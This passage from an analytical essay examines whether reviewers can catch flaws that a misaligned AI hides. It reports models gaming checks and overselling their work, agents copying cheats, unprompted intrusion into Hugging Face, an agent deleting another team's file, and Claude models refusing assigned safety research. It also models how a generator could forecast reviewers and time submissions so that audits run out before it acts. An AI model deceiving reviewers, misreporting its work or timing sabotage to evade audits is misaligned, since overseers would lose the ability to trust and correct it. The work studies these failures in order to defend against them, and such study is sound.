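- They could question the researchers, who had warned them to expect lies. To save time, the researchers promised to answer truthfully any factual question that the reviewers could have checked for themselves, such as how the programming language worked.

Wagner was inviting the public to try to find the bug, and the post does not include the original reviewers' results. Before an election, officials often cast some trial ballots and check that the machine counts them correctly. Yee and Wagner chose a bug that this test would miss. A misaligned AI would likewise choose flaws that a review would miss, if it could predict what the review would check.

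In another respect, the test was easier than the real problem. Wagner stresses that Pvote was an honest program with a bug added as an afterthought. Somebody who wrote the whole program could design the rest of it to hide the flaw. The Underhanded C Contest, held occasionally since 2005, has shown that skilled programmers can write harmful code that looks innocent.

Pvote's reviewers had to check only 100 lines, whereas a saboteur who carries out a whole research project can interfere at any stage. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that auditors with 90 minutes and AI help did not reliably tell sabotaged research from honest research. They were more suspicious of the sabotaged work in about 59% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They identified no sabotage in the two cases the saboteur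 had rated hardest to catch.

Reviewers don't learn where to look just by expecting an adversary. That expectation can also make honest work look suspicious, because real projects contain many odd choices and abandoned attempts. If sabotage is rare, a reviewer who treats every oddity as a sign of it will mostly accuse honest designers.

### Do reviewers miss the same flaws?

The 2021 code experiment gives an idea of how much Eckhardt and Lee's point about shared difficulty could matter for reviewers.

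Without a warning, developers missed the database flaw 35% of the time and the negative number flaw 79% of the time, which averages to 57% if each flaw is equally likely to be present. Three developers would then all miss the flaw 27% of the time, even if nothing links their mistakes except the flaw's difficulty. This is higher than the 18% we would get by cubing 57%, because the negative number is hard for all three. If a saboteur always uses the negative number, all three would miss it 49% of the time.

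AI reviewers might overlap even more, because developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models' answers to test questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to make highly similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in the same year that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them.

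These measurements come from older models answering test questions, and they don't translate directly into a rate of missed flaws. Two reviewers who approve the same dangerous program have automatically made the same mistake, so the relevant measure for inspection is how often one misses a flaw that the other has missed. Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss the same flaw 4% of the time. If the second reviewer misses half of the flaws that get past the first, that rises to 10%.

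The overlap is most worrying when the reviewer is a copy of the generator, as it often is when companies have AI agents review their own code. The two then have the same gaps in their knowledge. A misaligned generator can also privately review each candidate before submitting one, so it can largely foresee which candidates will pass, and that foresight is what makes selection dangerous. It is harder for the generator to test candidates in advance against a human reviewer or a model it can't access.

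### Who chose the flaws?

In nearly all of these experiments, the people who planted the flaws wanted to study reviewing, not to get the flaws past the reviewers. They needed flaws that some reviewers would find and others would miss, because a flaw that everyone misses can't show whether training or a checklist helps.

Braz and colleagues piloted their 2021 experiment on nine people, partly to see how often they found the flaws. In the 2022 paper, they report that 37% of participants found one flaw and 53% found the other, which suggests that neither was too easy or too hard to find. Avoiding those extremes is sensible in an experiment, but a saboteur would want to use the flaws that researchers would discard as too hard.

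Even with only the four flaws in the two code experiments to choose from, a saboteur who knew the results in advance could have done much better than average. Without a security prompt, developers missed 72% of the flaws on average, but they missed the error message 97% of the time. With a prompt, the average fell to 45%, but 68% of developers still missed the negative number. The prompt lowered both the average and the highest miss rate, but switching to the negative number would have cancelled much of that benefit.

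The four figures come from two different experiments, so this comparison is only a rough illustration. A real generator might have many more flaws to choose from, but it would have to predict which ones reviewers would miss without seeing the results. Professional reviewers with good tools and weeks to spend might also miss far fewer flaws of every kind. To test how well they find flaws chosen to get past them, an experimenter would have to let the saboteur study their earlier decisions before choosing, and include enough sound designs to measure how often they raise false alarms.

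## Do present AI systems produce work that looks better than it is?

Training a model on people's ratings comes close to letting a saboteur study the reviewers first, even if nobody intends any sabotage. That makes the evidence about present systems easy to misread. People who say that AI systems hide flaws could mean any of these:

- Training has shaped the systems to look successful, whether or not they are.
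- The systems can hide flaws when someone tells them to.
- The systems hide flaws without being told, for aims of their own.

There is plenty of evidence that training makes AI systems look more successful than they are, and some evidence that they can hide flaws when asked to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no unprompted sabotage in its tests, but a system that sabotaged carefully might also have passed them.

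### Two experiments from 2024

Developers often finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate sample answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this improves the answers or only their ratings. The study used two open models with seven billion parameters each, far weaker than today's systems.

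One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it in two ways, each with a different reward. One reward imitated the judgments of people who had evaluated such arguments without a time limit. The other imitated the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

The other model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a scoring model, so they watched how people checked programs. People mostly tried simple inputs and wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, although each problem had an average of 34.

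Then 35 people hired online judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether a piece of work came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong work accepted, before and after |
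|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The work itself became barely more accurate, if at all. In the first row, reviewers of the trained model's answers did worse than chance.

After training, the model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. One reviewer agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer separate, named parts, so reviewers relied more on running them. Many wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one example, a program written before training passed 58.3% of the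 problem's full set of tests, and its mistake was easy to find. A program written after training passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the reviewers tried.

The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the researchers had copied the reviewers' habits into the reward. But approval training also builds reviewers' habits into the reward, and both versions of the question task show the same effect with rewards learned from people. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models improved at the tasks and misled reviewers far less often when they were wrong. So the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

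The reviewers had only a few minutes, and the researchers didn't test whether reviewers with more expertise would have done better. The experiment is good evidence about quick ratings, which developers collect in large numbers, but weaker evidence about thorough audits.

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't guarantee that people can check its work. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer to school mathematics problems. The model became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible. As the solutions changed, contractors given 45 seconds for each one became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

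The researchers then trained for solutions that were easy to check. A small model, the *verifier*, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. For each problem, a much larger model, the *prover*, received either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earned a reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role, or with a wrong one in the sneaky role. They then trained a fresh verifier on a mixture that included the new solutions, and repeated the process.

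Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before the training, and far more of them were correct. The prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax".

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding a prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were correct. Against early verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, this drove accuracy below 20%. When the verifier had about ten times as much compute, the same attack failed after the first round, at least within the 8,000 training steps allowed. The stronger verifier was much harder to fool, as defenders of inspection would predict.

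This trend did not hold for verifiers as large as the prover, which did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. That would be a problem for companies that have an AI agent review its own code. The method also needs problems with known answers to determine which solutions to reward in each role, and people who want an AI to design something new usually don't have those answers.

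### Overselling on long tasks

Today's AI agents can work on a task for hours or days and then hand over a result with a written account of it. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes doing difficult projects with agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The agents often stopped early and reported that they had finished, left out the trickier parts, and mentioned problems only in passing or not at all. On very hard tasks, they quite commonly cheated without making this clear.

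For example, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published experiment and told it to be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its output. Its reports could include a long list of what it had done, sometimes with check marks, but the list didn't help a reader work out what was missing. When he asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said right away that it hadn't.

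Greenblatt also used separate copies of the AI as reviewers. They assessed straightforward work reasonably well if he told them to be critical and to ignore existing descriptions of it. But agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to a softer review. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

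A reviewer's rating could be "surprisingly poorly correlated with actual progress", partly because runs in which the AI cheated achieved less but looked better. Someone who ran the same project ten times and kept the best-reviewed result could therefore end up selecting for cheating.

This is one user's experience, and his use is unusual. Greenblatt chooses tasks that are hard to check and leaves agents to work alone for long periods, which he expects to bring out these problems. He also isn't always sure whether an agent was being misleading or just couldn't do the work. Other people told him that OpenAI's coding agent oversold its work less, and Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at finishing what it started.

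Greenblatt doesn't think the agents were sabotaging his work on purpose. He suspects that training on tasks that are hard to grade rewarded them for appearing to succeed, and that they picked up a loose collection of habits that create that appearance. For tasks like his own, he gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought something similar was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking isn't much easier than doing the work. Those are largely the tasks Carlsmith calls conceptual.

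*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that produced similar behaviour under more controlled conditions. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent method that people had invented and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's achieved none of it.

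Both write-ups suggested more success than this. The models had rerun nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten such runs will on average score 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. The models' working notes show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns briefly and for only some of the measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them.

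The write-ups also described the new methods in detail, though these did little and relied heavily on existing work that the write-ups barely acknowledged. Owen and Bye write that none of this was directly untrue. A reader could have checked every sentence and still come away with the wrong impression. The researchers found the problem because they had records of the models' work as well as the finished reports.

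They don't know whether the reruns were deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The notes make complete ignorance unlikely, but a model can write a correct warning and then fail to act on it.

### Loopholes in automatic checks

A system can find gaps in a check without anything like an intent to deceive. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, most of which ask for an object that is as large, small or dense as possible. A language model rewrites programs, a checker runs each one and scores the result, and the model then rewrites the higher-scoring programs again. In AlphaEvolve's usual mode, each program is a search method that may try millions of objects within its time limit.

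AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to most of the problems and improved on several. But it also found loopholes in the checkers, and the researchers call this a "cheating phenomenon". Some checkers tested only a limited number of points for a condition that should hold everywhere. For example, if a curve must never fall below zero and the checker measures it at 1,000 points, a curve that dips below zero between two of them would pass, and the dip might improve its score. Other checkers used a cheap language model whose answers were unreliable.

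Small gaps matter partly because even a rare exploit is likely to turn up among millions of attempts. AlphaEvolve also keeps what scores well and builds on it, so a partly successful exploit can lead to a better one.

Mathematicians have an advantage here because they usually know exactly what condition an object must satisfy, even if the checker only approximates it. They can therefore test a suspicious result more strictly. The experiment is evidence about automatic checks, and it doesn't show how often such results would fool a mathematician who examined them.

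In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

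Some of this cheating would not fool a careful reviewer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Someone who checked only the free space would have been satisfied, but the other team would soon have noticed.

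The rates also depend heavily on the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, where agents had to find hidden text without leaving the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. These were older models on different tasks, so the figures don't show how much newer models have improved.

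*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports that agents also pick up cheating from one another. The study covered 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work.

When agents had seen another agent's cheat being accepted, they cheated 94% of the time. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. In experiments that changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied it even when it was marked as rejected. The behaviour also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

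This matters for reviews that let agents see one another's submissions. A shared record of past verdicts shows a generator which tricks the review accepts, and so gives it some of the foresight that makes selection dangerous. But Vaid's agents cheated on automatic checks, and they might have been less willing to copy something that a person had called dishonest.

AISI found that asking models whether they had cheated was an unreliable way to detect cheating. Models sometimes failed to admit their attempts, and they called the attempts wrong in under half of cases. Some acknowledged the action but described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Greenblatt got more honest answers, but he asked whether a task was finished, and it is easier to answer "no" when the missing parts are obvious.

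### Hiding flaws on request

Kirchner and colleagues trained a "sneaky prover", a model whose reward depended on hiding mistakes. Its early wrong solutions often contained several obvious errors. Later ones were mostly sound but had a single subtle flaw, such as turning a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. The flaw took up less of the solution, but GPT-4 could still detect it. When GPT-4 rated the solutions in small portions, it gave the average portion higher marks in later rounds but still gave the worst one very low marks.

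Contractors also grew less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions. The researchers warn that this part of the study was a pilot with design flaws, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, a generator can get better at fooling human reviewers by practising on a small model, without access to the reviewers themselves.

In a related result, Anthropic researchers reported in October 2026 that a model instructed to write harmful training data got some of it through a safety screen (Balcells Obeso and colleagues).

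These results show that models can hide things when instructed or rewarded to, but not that they would do so otherwise. The results still make it harder to argue that people can rely on inspecting present systems' work because those systems couldn't conceal a flaw if they tried.

Tools that catch deception researchers have trained into a model on purpose may also fail on flaws that training produces by accident. Anthropic researchers had earlier trained a model to write vulnerable programs whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions, and built a detector that uses the model's internal activity. The detector scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own programming model, but it did little better than guessing, even after they improved it and searched for the best settings.

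One possible reason is that the model with the trigger had two ways of behaving, which a detector could learn to tell apart. Wen and colleagues' model had no such trigger. It may not even have represented its wrong programs as wrong, in which case there was no hidden knowledge to detect. Reviewers who rely on such a detector would need to test it on both kinds of model.

### Hiding flaws without being told

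The most serious threat to inspection is a system that hides flaws to serve its own aims. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a direct test for this with three Claude models from 2025 (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5). Each acted as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and worked on tasks meant to adjust the behaviour and independence of future models. A model with a goal of protecting itself or its successors would have had a reason to plant a bug or weaken a safeguard.

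The researchers found no sabotage in any of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do certain safety research, citing concerns such as the research direction or involvement in their own training. Refusals are a problem for anyone who needs the work done, but reviewers can easily see them.

A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. To reduce this risk, the researchers made the simulation resemble a real coding job. When they ran tasks from their institute's own use of Claude in the simulation, models could not reliably tell the resulting records from records of real use. But when asked, models could still tell from the tasks themselves which were sabotage tests and which were ordinary work. The researchers also warn that their method might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

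Rare sabotage could also go unseen. A model that sabotaged one in 1,000 suitable tasks would have about a 74% chance of sabotaging none in a sample of 300, but a company that gave it 100,000 such tasks could expect about 100 cases.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. This looks more like an extreme attempt to do well on the test than like sabotage for some unrelated aim, though the harm to the people whose computers the agents broke into may have been much the same either way.

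Greenblatt argues that models that seek apparent success could eventually give way to worse ones. If training rewards cheating, developers will notice some models misbehaving in use and change how they train. They will keep the methods whose models behave well where people can see them. Some of those models may be honest, but others may have learned to exploit training while behaving well in use. A scheming model would do the same, because behaving well in use helps it gain trust. Greenblatt notes that other kinds of model would fit this pattern too, so it doesn't show that schemers are likely. But choosing training methods by visible behaviour is itself a form of human review, and a misaligned model can pass it by behaving well where people can see.

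Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a broader case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. For misalignment that appears only in certain situations, it relies partly on safeguards, including reviews of proposed code changes. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that the models recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than Anthropic believes.

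METR reviewed that argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Evaluators who also rely on the models' limits would have to repeat the assessment for each more capable model.

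## What limits the generator's search?

Evaluators who rely on the current limits of AI models need to know how long those limits will last. To get a dangerous design into use, a misaligned generator has to predict how reviewers will respond, meet several requirements in one design, avoid exposing itself and foresee what will happen after approval. Greater capability helps with all of these, but some of the difficulty comes from chance or missing information, which intelligence alone can't overcome.

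### Predicting the reviewers

A generator with 100 dangerous candidates has a 63% chance of getting at least one past a review that misses 1% of them, but only if it knows which ones would pass. Suppose instead that it has a forecast that flags 80% of the candidates that would pass and 5% of those that wouldn't. Out of 10,000 dangerous candidates, 100 would pass, and the forecast flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 that would fail. A flagged candidate therefore has about a 14% chance of passing (80 out of 575).

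With this forecast, the generator has about a 14% chance of success, compared with 1% for a candidate picked at random. Generating more candidates won't raise that chance, because the generator can't tell the flagged ones apart. With perfect foresight, 500 candidates would make success almost certain.

False flags are the main problem. A forecast that flagged every candidate that would pass, but also 5% of the others, would raise a flagged candidate's chance of passing only to 17%. One that flagged 80% of the passing candidates but only 0.5% of the others would raise it to 62%. If a second forecast were as good as the original and its errors were unrelated, candidates flagged by both would pass 72% of the time. Fewer than 1 candidate in 100 would get both flags, so the generator would need a few hundred candidates to be fairly sure of having one.

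Stricter review also helps more when the generator can't perfectly predict which designs will pass. If the review accepted only 0.1% of dangerous designs and the generator's forecast stayed as good as before, a dangerous design that the forecast flagged as likely to pass would pass 1.6% of the time.

Scientific peer review gives some idea of how well an AI can predict people's verdicts. *PaperScorer* (2026) presents models that use a paper's anonymised text to predict whether AI conferences will accept it. It describes the decisions as noisy even without clues such as author names, so some outcomes can't be predicted from the paper alone. But a typical reviewer's score may not be hard to predict. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measured how closely AI reviewers' scores matched human ones on 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. Human reviewers matched each other at 0.835, where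 a higher number means a closer match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human reviewers at 0.882, GPT-5.5 at 0.811 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.791.

Models did worse in finance and accounting. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that a model given a simple prompt produced ratings of originality and significance that carried no information about how much a paper contributed. Editors say that contribution decides most cases. Researchers couldn't calibrate the model on referees' reports because they had only publication decisions, which are less detailed and arrive years later. A generator that never saw its reviewers' past verdicts would have a similar problem.

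Individuals are harder to predict than averages. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people would. Even when given a sample of someone's writing or a full personality profile, the models often gave answers close to the population average. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, and newer models may do better.

Even a very intelligent generator can't predict which reviewer it will get if the reviewer is chosen at random after the design is submitted. If its best candidate would get past 3 of 10 possible reviewers, it has a 30% chance of passing, however intelligent it is. This limit depends on the reviewers differing from one another. If all ten share a blind spot, choosing among them at random doesn't protect against a design that exploits it.

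### The optimizer's curse

A generator that picks its most promising candidate will probably overestimate it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this as a general problem with choosing by estimated value. In its simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. None of the estimates is biased, but the analyst tends to choose the one with the most favorable error.

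With 100 options instead of three, the average overestimate would be about 2.5. So having more candidates makes selection powerful when the generator has perfect foresight, but it also makes the generator more overconfident when its foresight is imperfect.

The effect shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They corrected an error in their original simulation in Smith and Winkler (2007). If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the average overestimate is 0.21 and the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time.

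As these figures show, a generator can overestimate its best candidate and still be right to prefer it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates overestimating an option from choosing the wrong one, and notes that someone who cares only about the outcome needs to choose the best option, whatever they expected from it. The curse matters most when the generator decides whether to submit a dangerous design or hand over a safe one and wait. An overconfident generator will submit dangerous designs when it should have waited, and reviewers will catch more of its attempts.

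A capable generator could correct for this by using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand, as Smith and Winkler recommend. The 14% above already includes this kind of correction. Candidates pass so rarely that most forecasts of a pass are wrong.

Testing on more questions also helps. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied small language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, tried them on a fixed set of questions and kept the best if it beat the current version. In runs where the researchers checked every version on 600 other questions, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements. The final score overstated accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when the model chose versions using 16 questions, but by only 1 to 5 points when it used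 256.

A generator that judged its candidates against 16 past verdicts would probably misjudge them in much the same way, and one that used several hundred would misjudge them much less. It could also set some verdicts aside to test the candidate it chose. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that were never used to choose instructions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

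Data on familiar designs may not help predict how unfamiliar ones will perform. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where a predictive model is accurate and well calibrated on past data but fails completely at the option it recommends. For example, a drug's benefit might rise with the dose up to a point and then fall to zero at the maximum. A model that misses the fall will recommend the maximum dose and predict a benefit close to the best achievable, but the patient will get none. The model was accurate for the doses people had been given, but the dose it recommended was not one of them.

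A generator looking for designs unlike any its reviewers have rejected would run the same risk. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a partial remedy in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They had a small language model generate up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem and let a scoring model choose one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers, as the scoring model increasingly chose strange answers it had overrated. When they lowered the scores of unfamiliar-looking answers, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers.

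The correction worked less well on a set of reasoning tasks unlike those used to train the system to recognize what was familiar. Accuracy on those tasks fell from 17.3% to 1.7% without the correction, and from 18.5% to 11.0% with it.

Such caution would keep a misaligned generator close to designs that reviewers had already judged, leaving it fewer kinds of harm to choose from. As generators improve and past verdicts accumulate, the optimizer's curse will probably stop being much of an obstacle for ordinary designs. It will remain an obstacle longer for new kinds of designs, because reviewers haven't judged any of them yet.

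### Working, harmful and approved

The generator needs a design that passes review, works well enough for people to want it, and causes the harm the generator is after. Suppose 1 random candidate in 100 works, 1 in 1,000 would cause the harm, and 1 in 100 would pass review. If these properties are independent, 1 candidate in 10 million has all three, so a generator drawing candidates at random would need about 10 million draws on average to find one.

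The properties are probably not independent in practice. A design that works well is more likely to pass, while a harmful one may be less likely to work or pass. The true number could therefore be much lower or much higher.

More seriously, the count assumes that the generator starts again with every draw. Suppose it can instead find a working design, then alter it until it is harmful, then alter it again until it would pass review. The attempts needed for each step now add instead of multiplying, so about 1,200 are enough. In the same way, a combination lock is much easier to open if each dial clicks at the right number. This stepwise search works only if the generator can recognise success at each step and the later changes don't undo the earlier ones.

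A designer who understands the problem may need very few attempts. Nearly all random arrangements of steel would collapse, but we learn almost nothing from this about how hard it is to design a bridge, because engineers don't work by testing random arrangements. Similarly, the ten million figure measures how rare a certain kind of design is among random candidates, and a generator that constructs its designs doesn't have to search through those candidates.

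Recent work on AI-designed algorithms shows that guidance can greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an AI agent that predicts why each change should help, then studies its failures case by case. The agent reached a top-ranked result with 2,100 calls to a language model. FunSearch, an earlier system that mostly varied programs and kept the higher-scoring ones, needed 2 million programs to solve one instance of a mathematical problem. Another system, ShinkaEvolve, set records on several tasks with as few as 150 samples. These systems worked on different problems, so comparing their numbers gives only a rough idea of how much guidance helps.

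The search can also be larger than the number of model calls indicates, because most of the programs AlphaEvolve wrote for Georgiev and colleagues ran their own searches at little cost.

But all these systems had an automatic checker that quickly scored every attempt. A generator can often check privately whether its design works, so needing a checker may not limit it much there. It usually can't check what the design will do in the world or how reviewers it can't access will judge it, so it has to rely on its own error-prone forecasts.

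Requirements can also contradict each other. If reviewers of the fire alarm check all four possible situations, they will reject any rule that keeps it silent during a fire in a power cut. A more capable designer has no advantage here, because no design can both fail in this way and pass the review. So as capability grows, the number of rare properties a design needs becomes a very weak protection, while a real conflict between harm and approval remains a strong one.

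### Exposure through repetition

Suppose each flawed submission has a 5% chance of exposing the generator, meaning that people recognise the flaw as deliberate. If the risks are independent, the chance of exposure over 50 submissions is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. To keep the total risk at 5% over all 50, the generator would have to reduce the risk of each to about 0.1%.

How much protection repetition gives depends on the generator's goal. Steering a field of research for years, or diverting a large sum in small amounts, would take many flawed submissions, so repetition strongly limits gradual sabotage. It does almost nothing to limit a single decisive act, such as planting a hidden way into an important computer system, which might be enough for some goals.

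The 5% may also be much lower than the rate at which reviewers find flaws, because most flaws look like honest mistakes. The auditors in Shenoy and colleagues' experiment could barely tell sabotaged research from honest research, even when they knew to look for sabotage. But people can still discover a flaw after approving the design. If ten flawed designs are in use and each has a 1% chance of being discovered each month, there is a 70% chance that at least one will be discovered within a year. People could then re-examine everything else the generator had made.

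Game theorists call this kind of contest an *inspection game*. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control in the 1960s and describes later applications in auditing, insurance and environmental protection. In a version from von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods. The inspectee sees each inspection and can break the rules in any period. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period and ends the game, but the inspector may never learn of violations in periods without an inspection.

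An inspectee may gain most from completing a series of violations, such as thefts that add up to enough nuclear material for a bomb. Suppose there are ten periods and the inspector can inspect three of them. Suppose also that the inspectee gains nothing until the series is complete, and that getting caught ends the series but carries no other penalty. The inspector's best schedule then makes every set of three periods equally likely to be inspected. Von Stengel's formula gives the inspectee's chance of completing a series of *k* violations as the number of ways to choose three periods from 10 − *k*, divided by the number of ways to choose three from ten.

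| Violations needed | Chance of completing them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 47% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 7 | 0.8% |

Penalties reduce the temptation further. With no penalty, the inspectee expects to gain 0.70 of the reward from a single violation. This falls to 0.48 if the penalty equals the reward, and to 0.03 if it is ten times as large. Whether people can impose a large penalty on an AI depends on its aims. A generator with long-term plans could lose a great deal if people stopped trusting it, much more than one that expects its developers to replace it next month.

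*Recursive Inspection Games* proves that an inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the inspectee intends or how many have already gone unnoticed, as long as the penalty is proportional to what the inspectee would have gained from the next violation. This is useful for reviewers, who are unlikely to know a misaligned generator's aims.

The smallest interesting case has two periods, one inspection and one intended violation, with a penalty for being caught equal to the reward for succeeding. The inspector should inspect the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise save the inspection for the second. If the inspectee violates in the first period, it succeeds two times in three and is caught one time in three, for an average gain of 1/3 of the reward. If it waits, then one time in three the inspector has already used the inspection and the inspectee can violate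 safely. Otherwise it complies and gains nothing, so the average gain is again 1/3 of the reward.

An inspector can do better by announcing the schedule's odds and binding itself to them, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. Von Stengel imagines the inspector using a roulette wheel whose odds the inspectee can verify. If both sides prefer no violation to a caught one, the inspectee obeys the rules until the inspections run out, then starts breaking them. The commitment has to be binding because an inspector who expects obedience would prefer not to inspect. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend the idea to inspections that can raise false alarms, and also find that the inspectee complies under reasonable assumptions.

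If a review team has a fixed number of thorough audits, a generator that can count them could wait until they run out before submitting a dangerous design. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspection and use a public randomising device to decide when to inspect, so that the inspections never visibly run out.

All of this assumes that an inspection catches any violation it coincides with. If thorough audits caught only half of the flaws, the chance of getting away with one violation in the ten-period example would rise from 70% to 85% under the same schedule. If the flaw were in a blind spot that no audit could detect, the chance would be 100%, and adding audits wouldn't lower it. Von Stengel's model shows reviewers how to spread their audits over time, but it leaves missed violations to further work.

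### After approval

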